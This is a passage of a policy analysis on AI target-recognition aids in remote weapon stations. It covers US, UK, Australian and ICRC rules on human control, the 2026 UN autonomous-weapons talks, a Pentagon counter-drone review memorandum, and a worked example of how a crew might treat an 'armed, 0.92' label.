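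The operator's screen must be readily understandable to trained operators, give clear feedback on the system's status, and show which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's. The technology and data sources must also be open to audit. A screen that shows "0.92" without indicating what the number measures is arguably not readily understandable.

Some uses also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. Here is how the rules would apply to a remote weapon station with live ammunition:

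| Who selects the target | Senior approval |
|---|---|
| The operator selects every target, and nobody intends the station to work in any other way | Not needed |
| The software selects drones, under an operator who can stop it, to defend a crewed vehicle or a staffed base against a sudden or mass attack | Not needed |
| The software selects people, under an operator who can stop it | Needed |
| The software selects targets with no operator supervising | Needed |

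The exemption in the second row covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, so the directive treats autonomous fire at people more strictly than autonomous fire at drones. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases. A commander must get approval before moving a station from an exempt use to one that requires it.

An operator who approves a label in advance has not selected a target. He may select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but under the directive a general class or a particular model doesn't count as such a group. Telling a station to engage anything it labels "T-72" would therefore make it an autonomous weapon for as long as the order stood. Just Security describes a harder case, in which an approved formation scatters before the weapons arrive. It is unclear whether the weapons may then search the area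 for the formation's individual tanks.

The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. How this applies is less clear when an operator accepts a wrong label. If he shoots a farmer whom the software marked "armed", he meant to hit the man in the box but not a farmer. The more natural reading is that this was an unintended engagement, but an investigator could also record it as human error and not count it in the software's error rate. Reviewers should ask for these cases to count against both the software and the procedure.

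The 2023 text may soon be out of date. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported on the president's order on 8 June, which allowed 90 days for updating the directive. That period would have ended in early September. No replacement seems to have been published by late November, though an unpublished one could exist.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The new text says that a human initiates actions in current systems, and envisages future systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. It also says that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", without saying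 which decisions are critical. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, says that the doctrine also urges caution about relying too heavily on AI output without human control.

### Britain, Australia and the Red Cross

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. Australia's 2019 working paper for the UN talks described a "system of control" that runs from design and legal review through training and rules of engagement to evaluation after use. Either government may have changed its position since then.

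Like the American position, the British and Australian positions let a state count earlier decisions as human control. A government could therefore satisfy any of the three on paper even if an operator watching a street had only three seconds and a labelled box on the screen for deciding whether to fire.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for new binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and any designed or used to apply force against people. The rules would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and limit where, for how long and in what situations they operate, for example by keeping them away from civilians.

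The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A station whose operator selects each person would fall outside its proposed ban. But if operators approve nearly every box the software draws within a second or two, it is debatable whether they or the software selected the person. A log of how often operators rejected wrong labels might settle the question, which can't be answered from the screen or a press release.

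### How the 2026 UN talks ended

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. A group of government experts adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the states had agreed on a definition but that the text was not yet public. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), mostly applied existing rules. It prohibited using these weapons against civilians and required their users to observe distinction, proportionality and precautions.

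Political support for going further looked broad. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that 163 countries voted on 29 October for a UN resolution on the subject. Six days before the vote, a Peruvian diplomat had proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted to finish in 2027.

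The UN conference that had to decide on rules for AI weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker result.

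Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, says that Russia led the opposition and that American delegates looked for a compromise. It lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that opposed a new binding law, but also says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one, which makes its account of Britain hard to follow.

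The outcome of the talks changes little for now for someone judging a remote weapon station. The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so any eventual agreement would probably not cover aided target recognition in which a person really makes the decision. Existing law applies to such systems whether or not there is an agreement.

### The American counter-drone memorandum

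While diplomats were arguing over new rules, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to speed up approval of counter-drone systems under the Pentagon's existing reviews. Its main provisions could affect how much evidence a reviewer sees.

Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than 10 days once the necessary information has arrived, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a department announcement reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Ten days may be enough to read good evidence but not to produce it, so the definition of "necessary" matters a great deal. A legal office could publish its requirements in advance, including the class list, the error rates for harmless objects, the test conditions and the limits on use. The 10 days would then start only when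 the maker had supplied all of this information.

ExecutiveGov reports that if another service or agency has already cleared a component, configuration, use or test result, officials must also use that paperwork to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. However, a detector's miss rate may differ between Colorado and Hawaii, even though a camera's electrical safety does not. The announcement refers to "comparable" decisions, and a reviewer could fairly argue that new terrain makes a recognition result less comparable.

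Officials are to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals where testing indicates low or manageable risk. These could suit recognition software. An approval might cover drones over one closed base for three months, exclude people and vehicles, and lapse after any model update. But a small test can make the risk look lower than it is.

Sensors that aren't weapons, such as passive ones, are supposed to be exempt from extensive legal review. This exemption needs careful reading because Bullfrog also finds its targets with passive sensors. A camera that only warns people of drones can reasonably qualify, but once its bounding boxes guide a gun, it performs functions that the 2023 directive treats as part of a weapon system.

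The memorandum puts more pressure on people who refuse than on those who approve. A refusal needs a signed explanation and goes to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone body. If an official hasn't acted within 30 days, the applicant must notify the secretary's office. Published summaries mention no similar requirement to explain an approval. Hegseth's reasoning is sound in one respect, since drones can kill soldiers while approval is pending. The department also says that the memorandum leaves the rules on operational use unchanged and authorises no breach of law. But a lawyer with weak evidence and a ten-day target may find it easier to approve than to refuse.

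*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a new version of the guidance, dated 5 November. The new version removes references to a deputy general counsel for unmanned systems, including a line about that lawyer helping to coordinate a review before fielding. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. Officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". None of the changes Vincent reports affects the 10-day target.

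### Is a retrained model a "material change"?

The memorandum bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The announcement doesn't define "material change" and applies the phrase only to safety reviews. The 2023 directive uses different tests. It requires a legal review for any "modification" of a weapon, and an autonomous weapon that already has senior approval needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ so much that the existing approval doesn't cover them.

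A maker could argue that retraining is routine maintenance because the gun, cameras and class list stay the same. If every new set of images restarted the process, crews would be left with a model that can't recognise the latest drones. The opposing argument is that the model determines which objects get a bounding box, and retraining can change how it treats any object. It would therefore be misleading to call the configuration "the same" because the hardware on the roof hasn't changed.

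The second argument is stronger, but it doesn't mean that every update needs a full review. Nobody can tell whether a new model creates a new risk until testers have compared it with the old one, so that comparison should come first. Its result should determine what further review the update needs. The table gives one sensible reading of the rules, not official guidance.

| Change | New safety review | Legal review |
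|---|---|---|
| More images of the same classes, and no sign of new errors on varied harmless objects | Probably not | A short written check against the earlier review |
| The new model marks ambulances as military trucks, which the old one didn't | Yes | Full |
| The maker adds "person" or "armed" to the class list | Yes | Full |
| Somebody lowers the threshold for people | Yes, if more harmless people get alerts | Full, if the earlier review relied on the old threshold |
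| The same model moves from a closed base to a public road | Yes, because the use has changed | Full |

A retrained model could also enter use without anyone reviewing its labeling errors. Safety reviewers may look mainly for hazards such as accidental firing and regard a wrong label as a legal matter, while the lawyers may rely on an earlier approval because the safety reviewers found no material change. One named person should have to decide, in writing, whether the earlier legal review still covers the new model.

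### Better judgement or a rubber stamp

Supporters of recognition aids point out that people perform badly without them. In the Canadian experiment, unaided volunteers shot at 15 to 25% of friendly soldiers. Unlike a detector, people get tired, frightened and angry. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued for years that armed robots could be more careful than soldiers because they need not fire to protect themselves. A remote station gives its human operator some of the same freedom, since someone behind armour can often safely take a second look.

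In June, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the new tools would give commanders better information faster while keeping human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision, NDTV reports. An aid could alert the gunner to an overlooked bystander, or show that the truck in the cross hairs is an ambulance. If an aid reliably prevented such mistakes, a force that left it switched off might be failing to take feasible precautions.

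There is a serious argument that labels and confidence scores lead crews to shoot fewer civilians, but no public trial seems to have shown this. The evidence so far is that devices that identified friendly forces reduced shots at them, and that highlighting people helped soldiers find them. To show a benefit for civilians, supporters would need matched trials of crews with and without the aid, in scenes with many civilians.

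Critics argue that an operator under pressure may let the confidence score replace his own judgement about whether he may shoot someone. That judgement is difficult and cannot be reduced to a number. The score is precise, but it measures only how closely the person resembles those labelled "armed" in the training images. An operator who relies on it merely agrees with the system, but he still carries the blame. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the UN talks in March, argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. TechSpot's doubts about Bullfrog's approval button reflect the same worry.

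The evidence for the critics' view is suggestive but mixed. The Patriot crew trusted a wrong classification, and soldiers who saw a threat estimate seemed to become less cautious about calling a distant figure an enemy, but West Point cadets followed wrong advice in only about 8% of cases. Critics would need to show that crews with confidence scores approve more harmless people as targets than crews without them, or check less before they approve.

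For drones in closed airspace, supporters of the label have the better case, because it gives the operator most of the information they need and delay can be deadly. When the targets are people, whoever wants to add the label should have to justify it. The presumption of civilian status already means that uncertainty counts against firing, and it would be odd to relax that presumption for a tool that can't detect whether someone is a civilian.

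Neither side pays enough attention to whether a label would lead a crew to shoot or to hold fire. A weak sign that someone is a child or a medic is a good reason to hold fire and look again, but a weak sign that someone is armed is no reason to shoot. It would therefore make sense to show "possible child" at a score of 0.3 and to require a much higher score before showing "armed". The drawbacks are that crews may learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong and that some real fighters will escape, but the software's errors would be less likely to kill civilians.

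### An alert at 0.92

Suppose a remote weapon station is mounted on a vehicle parked beside a road outside a village at harvest time. The crew is inside, under armour. The software draws a box round a man 400 metres away who is carrying something long, and the label reads "armed, 0.92".

The chance that this person is armed is much lower than the score suggests. If the maker calibrated the score on images in which half the people were armed, but only one passer-by in 100 is armed here, the chance is about 10%. Even that figure assumes the test images included people with rakes and crutches. At this distance, the image may also be too coarse to tell a rifle from a rake.

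| What the crew still has to find out | Where the answer may come from |
|---|---|
| Whether the label belongs to this man, now | The latest frame, and the frame in which the label first appeared |
| What he is carrying | The day camera, a closer observer, or watching how he uses it |
| Who he is | Radio reports of friendly patrols, local police and known fighters |
| What he is doing | Continued watching, with the picture zoomed out as well as in |
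| Who is near him, including behind him | A search of the scene by eye, outside the boxes |
| What it would cost to wait | The danger to this crew and to anyone without armour |

So far the crew knows only that a man may be carrying a rifle. He isn't threatening anyone and the crew has time, so they should wait. They can keep him in view, ask headquarters who else is in the area, and perhaps call out a warning. A second crew member should look at the picture without the label.

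Suppose he now kneels and raises the object to his shoulder, pointing it towards the vehicle. The score may still be 0.92, but this movement is much better evidence than the label. It isn't conclusive, because surveyors and photographers also point equipment at vehicles. If the crew can safely wait a few more seconds or drive behind a wall, it should. If soldiers on foot are standing beside the vehicle, waiting may get one of them killed, and the crew may be justified in firing if it reasonably believes an attack is imminent. Lawyers could disagree about this case, but they would argue about his movements, the distance and the alternatives, and a score of 0.97 instead of 0.92 would do little to settle the argument.

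If a man the system has labelled "armed" opens fire, the crew can see that he is taking part in the fighting and no longer needs the label. The crew may then shoot back, as long as the expected harm to people near him isn't excessive. If he puts down what he is holding and raises his hands in surrender, the crew must not shoot him, even if the screen still shows "armed".

Most such alerts will probably end less clearly, for example when the man walks behind a house and nobody finds out what he was carrying. The crew should then let him go, pass on what it saw, and record the alert as unresolved.
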